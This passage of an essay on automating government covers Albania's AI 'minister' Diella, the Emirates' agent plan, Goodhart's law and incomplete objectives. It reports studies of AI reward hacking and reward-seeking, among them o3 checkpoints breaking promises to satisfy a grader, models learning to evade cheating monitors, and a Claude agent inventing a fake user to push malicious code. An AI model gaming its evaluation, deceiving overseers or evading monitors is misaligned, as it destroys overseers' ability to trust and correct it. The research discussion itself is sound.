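Gooen suggests that AI could make very high standards feasible, such as 99.99% integrity for a team of 20. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance of being offered and taking a bribe in a given year. The whole team then stays honest in about 82% of years (0.99²⁰). To raise this to 99.99%, an AI monitor would have to stop all but about one in 2,000 of the bribes. To be 95% confident that it was this reliable, testers would need to see it stop about 6,000 staged bribes without missing any. Even then, real conspirators might behave differently from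 the testers. A monitor could still do a lot of good with a much lower success rate, but the 99.99% figure isn't credible without this kind of evidence.

One reader of the essay worried that if AI did the work of civil servants, leaders would need fewer people's cooperation. Leaders now rely on thousands of civil servants to supply information and carry out orders, and the reader thought this probably stops some terrible ideas. Gooen replied that small bureaucracies often behave better than large ones, and that government might employ more people under this plan. A larger staff would keep the check in place, but a government trying to save money could use the same tools to cut staff.

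### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closest to giving an AI a seat in government. On 11 September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included an AI system called Diella. According to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025), Diella would oversee all public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Rama promised that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and that tenders, the competitions for public contracts, would be "100 percent free from corruption".

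Diella doesn't seem to have legally become a minister. Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, and the president's decree of 15 September did not list Diella as a member, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The decree made Rama responsible for establishing and running the virtual minister, and Albania's Council of Ministers describes his role the same way.

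Three days later, two screens in parliament showed Diella, as an avatar of a woman in traditional dress, giving a three-minute speech. The speech, quoted in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025), included the claim that Diella has "no personal ambition or interests". This may be true of the software, but the people who build and control it have ambitions and interests. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They believed the government would use Diella to hide corruption, though they did not explain how. The cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

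Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find services and documents on the government's website. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft. A month after the appointment, DW reported that the government had released no details of its training data, code or human supervision, and quoted an IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, who called it "just a chatbot". *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Semanaj still saw no public evidence that it could make decisions on its own. That month the project won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai.

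Shehu also describes a lawsuit by Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses. Bisha says she agreed only to let the website's chatbot use them for a year, and she is asking for €1 million in damages. The government says her claim has no basis.

AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, is also under criminal investigation. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior officials there. Prosecutors accuse officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that courts have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur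 and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against AKSHI tenders.

These allegations are unproven. By August 2026 the agency's director and deputy director and two company owners faced charges, but none of them had been indicted. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. In early November the former director was still under investigation, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. By then the High Court had replaced house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report to the police twice a month.

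The case doesn't show that Diella is corrupt, but it does show why the promise of incorruptibility is incomplete. Although software can't take bribes, the people who write its instructions, supply its data or choose its contractor can. For example, an official might write a tender that requires a certificate only one company holds. A program that applied this requirement perfectly would reject every other bidder.

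More than a year after the appointment, the procurement system that Diella is supposed to help run was still at the planning stage. On 10 November 2026 Rama said in Paris that he was aiming to run procurement entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. A week later he said Albania was ready to start building the new system. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer had to collect the documents. It would also oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids.

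People would still make the decisions. In Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*, Rama announces a second assistant, Gjon, and says that losing bidders will be able to check the process by hand. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, had earlier hoped to introduce AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, apparently 2027. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that a United Nations agency will provide six months of technical support.

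This design is much more cautious than an incorruptible minister, and probably better. A company that loses a contract could see the reasons for an official's decision and challenge it, but the official could still take a bribe. The system would help only if ignoring its advice left a record that somebody honest was likely to read.

Rama also cited figures to show that procurement had already improved. Direct negotiations without prior notice fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If these figures reflect real progress, Albania made it almost entirely without AI. They also don't fully measure honesty, because several companies can bid for a contract after secretly agreeing who will win.

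### The Emirates' plan

In April 2026 the government of the United Arab Emirates approved a broader plan to move half of government sectors and services to AI agents within two years. An agent is a program that can carry out a task of several steps without a person directing each one. It might check an application, ask for a missing document, issue a permit and update the register.

In late 2025 Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, added a feature to its government services app that can handle recurring tasks such as renewing licences and paying bills. An agent that issues permits in this way applies a written code. The federal government had also announced that an AI system would join the cabinet from January 2026 as an advisory member without a vote, a role close to Gooen's design.

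The 50% target doesn't measure how much judgement people would give up. Renewing a driving licence and deciding whether a family may stay in the country are both government services, but a mistake in the second does far more harm. A government could reach 50% by automating only routine renewals, or it could also automate decisions like those in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

Moving services to agents does not by itself change who is responsible for them. Under the Emirates' federal constitution, ministers answer collectively to the president and to the Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates. People in the Emirates can complain about an agent's decision, but they cannot vote out the rulers who approve its aims, whereas Albanians who dislike what Rama does with Diella can vote against his party.

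## Why do these designs end up pursuing the wrong target?

A health minister can ask an experienced official to look after the sick in a district without giving detailed instructions. The official will weigh shorter surgery queues against home visits to frail people as each decision comes up. A formula or a program can't make these decisions until somebody has specified what counts and by how much. Taking judgement out of everyday decisions therefore moves it to the people who write the specification, who have to exercise it before they have seen the cases.

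The people who set a government's target usually write down a proxy for what they want. Some things people want from a government, such as trust, have no unit of measurement. Others, such as a school's effect on its pupils' lives, take decades to appear. People also tend to leave out benefits they have never had to do without. The Emirates can count the services that agents run much more easily than they can tell whether the agents treat residents well. Futarchy's welfare measure would have similar gaps.

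### Surgery and home visits

Suppose a health service has 100 units of staff time. It spends x units on surgery and y on home visits to frail people, and the true value of its work is √x + √y. The square roots mean that each extra unit spent on either activity does less good than the one before. At first x and y are both 36, so the value is 6 + 6 = 12, and 28 units are idle. The service would do best by spending 50 units on each, for a value of about 14.1.

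Operations are easy to count, but the good done by a home visit is hard to measure, so the government has a program maximise only √x.

| Surgery (x) | Home visits (y) | Proxy (√x) | True value (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 36 | 7.1 | 13.1 |
| 64 | 36 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 81 | 19 | 9.0 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 9.7 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The program uses the idle staff first, which doesn't reduce home visits, so the true value rises with the proxy. Once x reaches 64, adding more surgery requires cancelling visits. The next unit of surgery adds about 1/(2√64), or 0.06, to the true value, but the lost visits subtract about 1/(2√36), or 0.08. The true value therefore falls, while the proxy keeps rising until no visits are left.

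An evaluator who assessed the program when x was 64 would rightly call it a success and might recommend more of the same. Even at 90, the service would be better than it was at the start. Early results are therefore weak evidence of what will happen when a more capable program pushes the proxy further.

### Rewarding the part that can be measured

Economists have studied a version of this problem in how people are paid. When Americans were debating whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, critics said that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model in which paying for test scores can have this effect.

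In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only noisy signals of that effort, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each signal. The worker dislikes risk, so tying pay to a noisy signal is expensive. In the main version, the worker minds only the total amount of effort, not how it is divided, so a higher rate for one task draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it. The best contract may be a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure some of the work well and the worker responds strongly to money.

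The health service is a simple case without the risk. Suppose its staff will willingly work 72 units for a fixed wage and don't mind which task they do, so they split their time as asked and produce a value of 12. A bonus for surgery might persuade them to work all 100 units. But each unit would then earn them more in surgery, so they would do nothing else, and the value would fall to 10 despite the extra work. The bonus is harmful only if staff would do a reasonable amount without it. If they would otherwise do nothing, even 10 would be an improvement.

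Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two remedies besides weaker incentives. An employer can separate the jobs, so that one worker does the measurable tasks and earns a bonus while another does the rest for a mostly fixed wage. The surgeons' bonus then can't draw staff away from home visits. The employer can also restrict competing activities. A salesperson on commission has a reason to get back to selling, but a bureaucrat on a fixed wage does not, so it makes sense to restrict the bureaucrat's private business more strictly. Some government red tape may exist because nobody can measure the work well enough to reward it.

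Neither remedy stops people from faking the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

### Leaving something out of the objective

A program that only maximises its stated objective has no goodwill to make up for gaps in that objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what such a program does when its objective is incomplete. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, but the designer can include only some of them in the objective. The model assumes that more of any attribute is better, that resources are limited, and that the program eventually raises its objective as high as possible.

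Their example is a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The health service example has the same form with two attributes, since the squares of √x and √y also add up to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A machine given only revenue and engagement to maximize would raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

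The first theorem is that if the machine settles down, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could still trade some of an omitted attribute for a little more of a mentioned one, so it would not have settled down.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to get bad enough. The health service doesn't meet the last condition, because home visits can't fall below zero and the value never drops below 10. If the value were √x + ln y, it would fall without limit as y approached zero. This might be the case if y were food or clean air.

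Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show ways to avoid this result. One is to stop the machine from changing anything the objective leaves out. The program could then use only the idle staff and would stop at 64 and 36, with a value of 14. But it would need a list of everything it must not touch, which nobody could write in the first place. Researchers have tried to limit a machine's total effect on the world instead, but this is hard to do reliably.

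The other way is to keep correcting the objective. When the service reaches 64 units of surgery and 36 of home visits, another unit of home visits is worth more than another unit of surgery, so a supervisor should switch the target to home visits. Fourteen units later the service is at 50 and 50, and the supervisor should stop it. The guarantee requires that the machine doesn't waste resources, that it moves slowly compared with the checks, and that it leaves the supervisor free to change the target. If it moves one unit a day and the supervisor checks weekly, the second check will come when the service is at exactly 50 and 50. If the supervisor checks every 30 days, the service will overshoot to 34 and 66, for a value of 13.95, slightly worse than before the switch.

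The model may be too pessimistic about government in one respect, because public aims don't always compete. Home visits can prevent falls that would have led to surgery, so a program with a long enough time horizon might protect the visits without explicit instructions to do so.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, explains them with examples.

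Regressional Goodhart happens because a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. Suppose a ministry hires whoever scores highest in an exam where ability and luck contribute equally to differences in scores. A candidate who scores 20 points above average will then typically be only 10 points above average in ability. Hiring the top scorer is still the best choice available, but the ministry should expect that person to be somewhat less able than the score suggests.

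In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal in the usual range but not outside it. A hospital that raises the share of occupied beds from 60% to 80% is probably making better use of them, but at 100% it has no beds for the victims of a bus crash. This failure is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because there may be no sign of it in data from the usual range.

Sometimes the proxy and the goal are correlated without one causing the other, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes as the causal form. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, partly because their parents are well educated. If a government posted books to every family, the number of books in homes would rise much more than grades would.

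The adversarial form requires someone who gains by manipulating the measure. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rats' tails. Officials began to see live rats without tails, and inspectors found people breeding rats for the bounty. The British banks that arranged loans in forms the monetary controls didn't count are another example.

These mechanisms need different remedies. Better data will help when exam scores depend partly on luck, and a controlled trial would show that the books don't work, but neither will do much to stop people from breeding rats.

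### Searching harder

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that whether optimizing a proxy is merely useless or harmful depends on the tail of the proxy's errors, meaning how often very large errors occur.

Suppose a government scores proposals and adopts the highest-scoring one. The proposals' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The government could use either of two scoring systems. The first makes errors that follow the same bell curve. The second scores 999 out of every 1,000 proposals exactly, but the remaining one contains a loophole that adds a huge and unpredictable amount to its score, whatever its true value.

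| Proposals compared | Average true value of the winner, ordinary errors | Average true value of the winner, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The second system looks much more accurate, and it is the better choice for up to 100 proposals. With 10,000, at least one proposal almost certainly has a loophole, and the government would do no better than choosing at random. A cabinet that considers a dozen options may never have this problem, but a program that generates and scores 10,000 would have it immediately. A measure that worked well for human officials could therefore fail when a machine takes over.

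*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes benign Goodhart, where optimisation stays useful, from weak Goodhart, where it becomes useless, and strong Goodhart, where it does harm. The worse cases arise as large errors become more common relative to large differences in true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the true value. This is realistic, since a loophole may raise a bad proposal's score more than a good one's.

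*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a stronger result about how much a designer would have to specify. It measures the information that a proxy carries about the true aim in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will cause a catastrophe. But with any amount of information, some proxy improves on the present state of affairs if people limit the agent's capabilities enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. The health service follows the same pattern, since the program does well as long as something stops it near 64.

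*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also shows that a small mistake in the objective, such as slightly rewarding a means to an end, can make an agent give up the end. Suppose a job centre scores one point for each month somebody spends in training and ten when that person finds a job, after which the training place stays empty for 20 months. A month of training followed by a job earns 11 points in 21 months, or about half a point a month. Keeping the same person in training forever earns one point a month, so the centre scores highest if nobody ever gets a job.

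Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI. They assume that a task has several qualities that matter, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the AI's effort is limited, and that training makes the AI respond to the evaluation. They prove that the AI will neglect the qualities that the evaluation leaves out, whatever training method its designers use.

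They also argue that this gets worse as an AI gains tools, because each pair of tools can interact. If every pair interacts, and each tool and each pair adds one quality that matters, ten tools have 55 such qualities (10 + 45) and a hundred have 5,050. Evaluators who check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with a hundred. A government also has many interacting parts, but one broad measure, such as life expectancy, can reflect many interactions at once, even if it doesn't show which of them went wrong.

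Wang and Huang's theorem is weaker than its title might suggest. It compares an AI that gives some weight to the true aim with an ideal AI. If the health service's program gave equal weight to its score and to the true value, it would maximise √x + ½√y. It would choose 80 units of surgery and 20 of home visits, for a value of 13.4. This is worse than the ideal 14.1 but much better than the 12 it started with.

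### Counting cost instead of need

A proxy can do serious harm even when nobody games it. American hospitals and insurers offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses, and many use software to find these patients. By industry estimates, such software is applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a typical program at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients with the top 3% of scores qualified automatically for the extra care, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

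The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but the tool's makers had trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score needed to qualify automatically, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

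This happened because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest that poverty, mistrust and discrimination all contribute. Leaving race out of the tool's inputs didn't help, because the bias was in the spending it was predicting. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker black patients below it until the marginal patients were equally ill. This raised the black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

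They then trained three new predictors in the same way on the same data and changed only the target.

| What the tool predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

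The tools predict the three targets with fairly similar accuracy, but the choice of target greatly affects which patients they help. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing cost as the target with an index of cost and health reduced this difference by 84%, to 7,758.

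This result is encouraging because the repair needed no new kind of algorithm. But somebody had to suspect that the target was wrong and have a second measure to compare it with, since testing the tool against the original target would have shown that it worked. The new target is also a proxy, because a record of chronic illness depends on somebody having diagnosed it.

### Learning the aim instead of stating it

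Perhaps nobody needs to write the aim down, because a machine could infer what people want from what they do or say. A language model asked to run the health service would surely have learned that home visits matter.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) cites a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can deduce an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour alone. A finance minister who cuts taxes before every election may want lower taxes or may be giving in to temptation. Ministers' mistakes are the reason for wanting to replace them with a machine, but a machine that learned from their decisions would need to know which ones were mistakes.

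The usual alternative is to ask for ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the AI towards answers that this program scores highly. The score is a proxy for people's ratings, which are a proxy for what would be good for them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one model in place of the human judge and trained others to imitate its ratings. Optimising for the imitators' scores first raised the judge's score and then lowered it, much like the health service's value. An imitator might learn that long answers are usually good and then reward length even when it doesn't improve the answer.

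Raters can also approve of work they can't check. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes a test in which nine people tried to tell from an AI's written answer whether it had read files one at a time, as it said it would, or all together. They couldn't do this reliably. A minister reading a report from an AI agency would often have the same difficulty.

More recent evidence suggests that some models learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, two things people often confuse. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and a simple program that has no concept of a score can do it. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly if it predicts that the grader will catch cheating.

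*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training. The researchers trained two copies of the same version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other it was the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

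| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

If the late version had followed its developers' wishes, the results would have gone the other way. In a separate example, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model followed the grader's criterion. These versions had received no safety training, so the figures show that training for ability alone can produce this tendency and that more training can strengthen it. They don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

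In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a developer of training from human feedback, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" and people are powerless to stop them. Christiano put the chance at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible.

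Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's argument that training rewards a system for a high score rather than for helping anyone, and that systems are learning to game the grading. His example was a Claude agent in a British government safety evaluation, which posted malicious code and then invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer that the change was reasonable. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said systems can detect when people are testing them and adjust to what the evaluator seems to be looking for.

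The coin-flip probability is Christiano's own estimate and doesn't come from any of the theorems. Experiments directly support the narrower point about grading, which is enough to undermine the idea that learning solves the problem. A machine may understand very well what people want and still pursue their approval instead, and its behavior will look the same either way as long as people can check its work.

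### Making a poor measure safer

Governments still have reason to measure things. The health service improved a lot before its target did any harm, and several fairly ordinary precautions would have kept most of the improvement.

| Precaution | Surgery | Home visits | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stop when the idle staff are busy | 64 | 36 | 14.0 |
| Require at least 30 units of home visits | 70 | 30 | 13.8 |
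| Count home visits at half their true value | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| Judge only one task, chosen at random afterwards | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |

Weak optimisation works best if someone knows roughly where to stop. A government can also limit how many options a program searches, or let it choose at random among the best tenth of options so that it is less likely to choose one that exploits a loophole. This gives up some of the benefit of a capable machine.

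Adding measures can help even if they are crude. Counting home visits at half their value recovers most of the loss, and requiring a minimum number of visits does slightly better without anyone having to put a value on a visit. But the minimum has to be about right, and neither method protects something nobody thought to include.

Hiding the measure gives the best result in the table. If the program can't predict which task the government will judge, it does best on average by maximising ½√x + ½√y, which is half the true value. But this works only if both tasks can be measured. Secret standards are also awkward for a government, since people can't obey or challenge a rule they don't know. The government can avoid most of that difficulty by publishing everything an inspector might check and choosing the actual checks at random.

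Continued correction is probably the most important precaution, because it can deal with omissions that nobody foresaw, but it is more complicated with AI systems that learn from being corrected. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, then remove those parameters after training. This also reduced cheating that the monitors hadn't detected, but so far only in small models with simple monitors.

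### Officials have targets too

Human officials can pursue the wrong target too, as the Greenville teacher and the people who kept Robodebt going did. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study could overrule the tool's scores, but they made little difference to who joined the programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health in each score band.

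Still, officials usually do less damage with a bad target than a perfect maximiser would. They consider fewer options, get tired, and care about things besides their score. A nurse told to maximise operations will probably keep visiting a patient who has nobody else. People can also see when a target has become absurd. The administration in Hanoi cancelled its bounty after inspectors found the rat farms, though the bounty accounts alone would not have shown the problem.

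A language model might notice the absurdity sooner than an official would, but noticing helps only if the system gives weight to the original aim and has permission to act on it. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, some models acknowledged the conflict between the grader and the developers in their written reasoning and still did what the grader rewarded. A hospital manager who sees home visits fall to five units can ring the ministry or quietly ignore the target. Designers could let a program do the same, but that would give it the discretion the target was supposed to remove.

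## Can rules be complete enough to need no interpreter?

Even a government with the right aim would have to apply it to cases nobody foresaw. Plato's *Statesman*, from the fourth century BCE, contains an early argument that written rules can't do this alone. The main speaker, a visitor to Athens, says people differ too much and circumstances change too often for any simple rule to be best for everyone at all times. He compares law to "a stubborn and ignorant man" who won't let anyone disobey his orders or ask a question, even when they have thought of something better.

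Lawmakers use general rules anyway, the visitor says, because nobody could sit beside every citizen for life saying what to do. Athletics trainers likewise set a whole class the same exercises because they can't plan for each body. A physician who goes abroad leaves written instructions for the patients. But if the physician comes home early and conditions have changed, it would be ridiculous to insist on the old treatment.

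Plato's visitor would therefore let an expert ruler depart from the rules, but he would forbid everyone else to do so. Laws draw on long experience and careful discussion, so an official who breaks them for money or to do someone a favour, without an expert's knowledge, will do more harm than the laws would. No human ruler is born obviously superior, as he thinks the ruler of a beehive is, so people have to meet and write laws. He calls this second best and admits that it has serious drawbacks. If ship's captains and doctors had to follow rules voted by an assembly, and nobody could do research that questioned the rules, navigation and medicine would be ruined.

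Nine in ten bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it would have, but the rest seem to have known something it didn't take into account. Whether to let people depart from a rule depends on how common such knowledge is and whether anyone can identify the people who have it.

### Exceptions and emergencies

Aristotle generally preferred law to a ruler's will, but in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that laws sometimes need correcting. A law has to be general, and on some subjects no general statement is right in every case. When an exception arises, a judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle calls this equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the stone. Thomas Aquinas later gave the example of a besieged city with a law that the gates must stay shut. If the enemy is chasing some of the city's defenders back to the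 walls, the guards should open the gates, because the lawmakers wanted to protect the city. Aquinas would let people decide this for themselves only when there is no time to ask someone in authority.

Equity still ties the judge to the lawmaker's purpose, but John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) gives the executive a broader power, called prerogative, to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". The executive needs this power because legislatures are slow, don't always sit and can't foresee everything. If a house is on fire, someone may have to pull down an innocent neighbour's house to stop the fire from spreading. Locke also saw that prerogative is dangerous in good hands. People let good princes, who used this power well, exceed the law, and later princes claimed the same power for worse purposes.

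Both ideas are hard to build into an automatic government. If the designers list the emergencies in which a program may break its rules, they will leave some out. If the program decides what counts as an emergency, it has prerogative, with the dangers Locke described.

### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a simple rule to show why gaps remain. Suppose a council bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart later called this uncertainty at the edge of a general rule its open texture. He argued that it arises because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and because their aim is partly unsettled until someone has to decide a new case. The councillors wanted peace and quiet, but they may never have considered how much of it to give up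 for a child's electric car, so whoever decides that case makes their aim more definite.

The council could write a more precise rule, such as a ban on anything with a motor of more than 250 watts, except emergency vehicles on duty. This would settle most arguments about electric bicycles. But it would also ban a 400-watt mobility scooter, and people would still have to decide whether a hovering delivery drone is "in" the park and when an ambulance is on duty. The council could add rules for interpreting the rule, but Hart pointed out that these would also be general rules with uncertain edges, so somebody would eventually have to apply the words without further instructions.

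Hart thought that rules could settle everything in advance only in a world with a limited number of features, all of them known. Even in that world, just 30 yes-or-no features would produce 2³⁰, or more than a billion, possible cases. A computer could store an answer for each case, but someone would have to choose the answers, and a 31st feature would double the number of cases.

Hart nevertheless believed that most cases are clear. His critic Lon Fuller doubted that the words alone make them clear. Fuller imagined a group of patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but the councillors probably didn't mean to ban this one. If Fuller is right, a machine that applied rules using only the meanings of their words would make mistakes even in cases that look easy.

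### Settling things now or later

Lawmakers can still choose how much to settle in advance. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, settles in advance what the law requires. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves much of that decision to whoever judges the case. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply.

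Suppose a regulator spends $500,000 researching a rule on how to dispose of a chemical, and the rule then costs $100 a case to apply. A standard that only requires "safe disposal" costs $20,000 to write, but each case needs expert witnesses and costs $2,100. The rule saves $2,000 a case, so it is cheaper overall after 240 cases (480,000 / 2,000). For a chemical that causes one dispute a decade, the research would be a waste. The public's costs matter too, because under the standard every firm has to pay for advice or guess what a court will later consider safe.

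### Who decides when a contract is silent?

People who write contracts have to make the same choice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

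Some gaps in contracts are oversights, and others would cost more to fill than filling them is worth. Parties also leave out things a court couldn't verify, such as whether a worker was really trying. They may leave a gap because they expect to know more later, and plan to renegotiate or let a court fill it. Sometimes one party notices a gap but keeps quiet because raising it would reveal something useful to the other side.

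Somebody must then have the right to decide matters the contract doesn't cover. Economists call this the residual right of control, and it usually comes with ownership. A standard result is that it should go to the party whose choices outside the contract have the larger effect on the value the two produce together. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied this approach to private prisons in 1997. A contract can specify the size of the cells, but not how guards should handle every confrontation. A private owner can hire cheaper, less experienced guards and keep the savings. A public manager needs the government's approval for such changes and gains little from them. The manager therefore has less reason to cut quality, but also less reason to look for improvements.

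Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a machine's objective is like an incomplete contract. Suppose a company rewards a robot for every box it carries across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either would walk around it. The worker knows that courts, employers and other people would treat breaking the vase as wrong, so avoiding it is an implied term of the contract. A fixed rule to protect vases wouldn't be enough, because if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can consult a society's norms as people do, instead of machines with a particular set of norms built in.

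Today's language models can describe the implied term about the vase, which was much harder for a machine in 2018. But the worker also has reasons to respect the term, including guilt, reputation and the risk of paying for the damage. A machine needs some substitute for these, and a human supervisor may not be enough. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to decide in practice. A minister with the formal authority to overrule an AI agency may have little real authority if the minister understands cases only through the agency's own reports.

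### Officials who may only follow the rules

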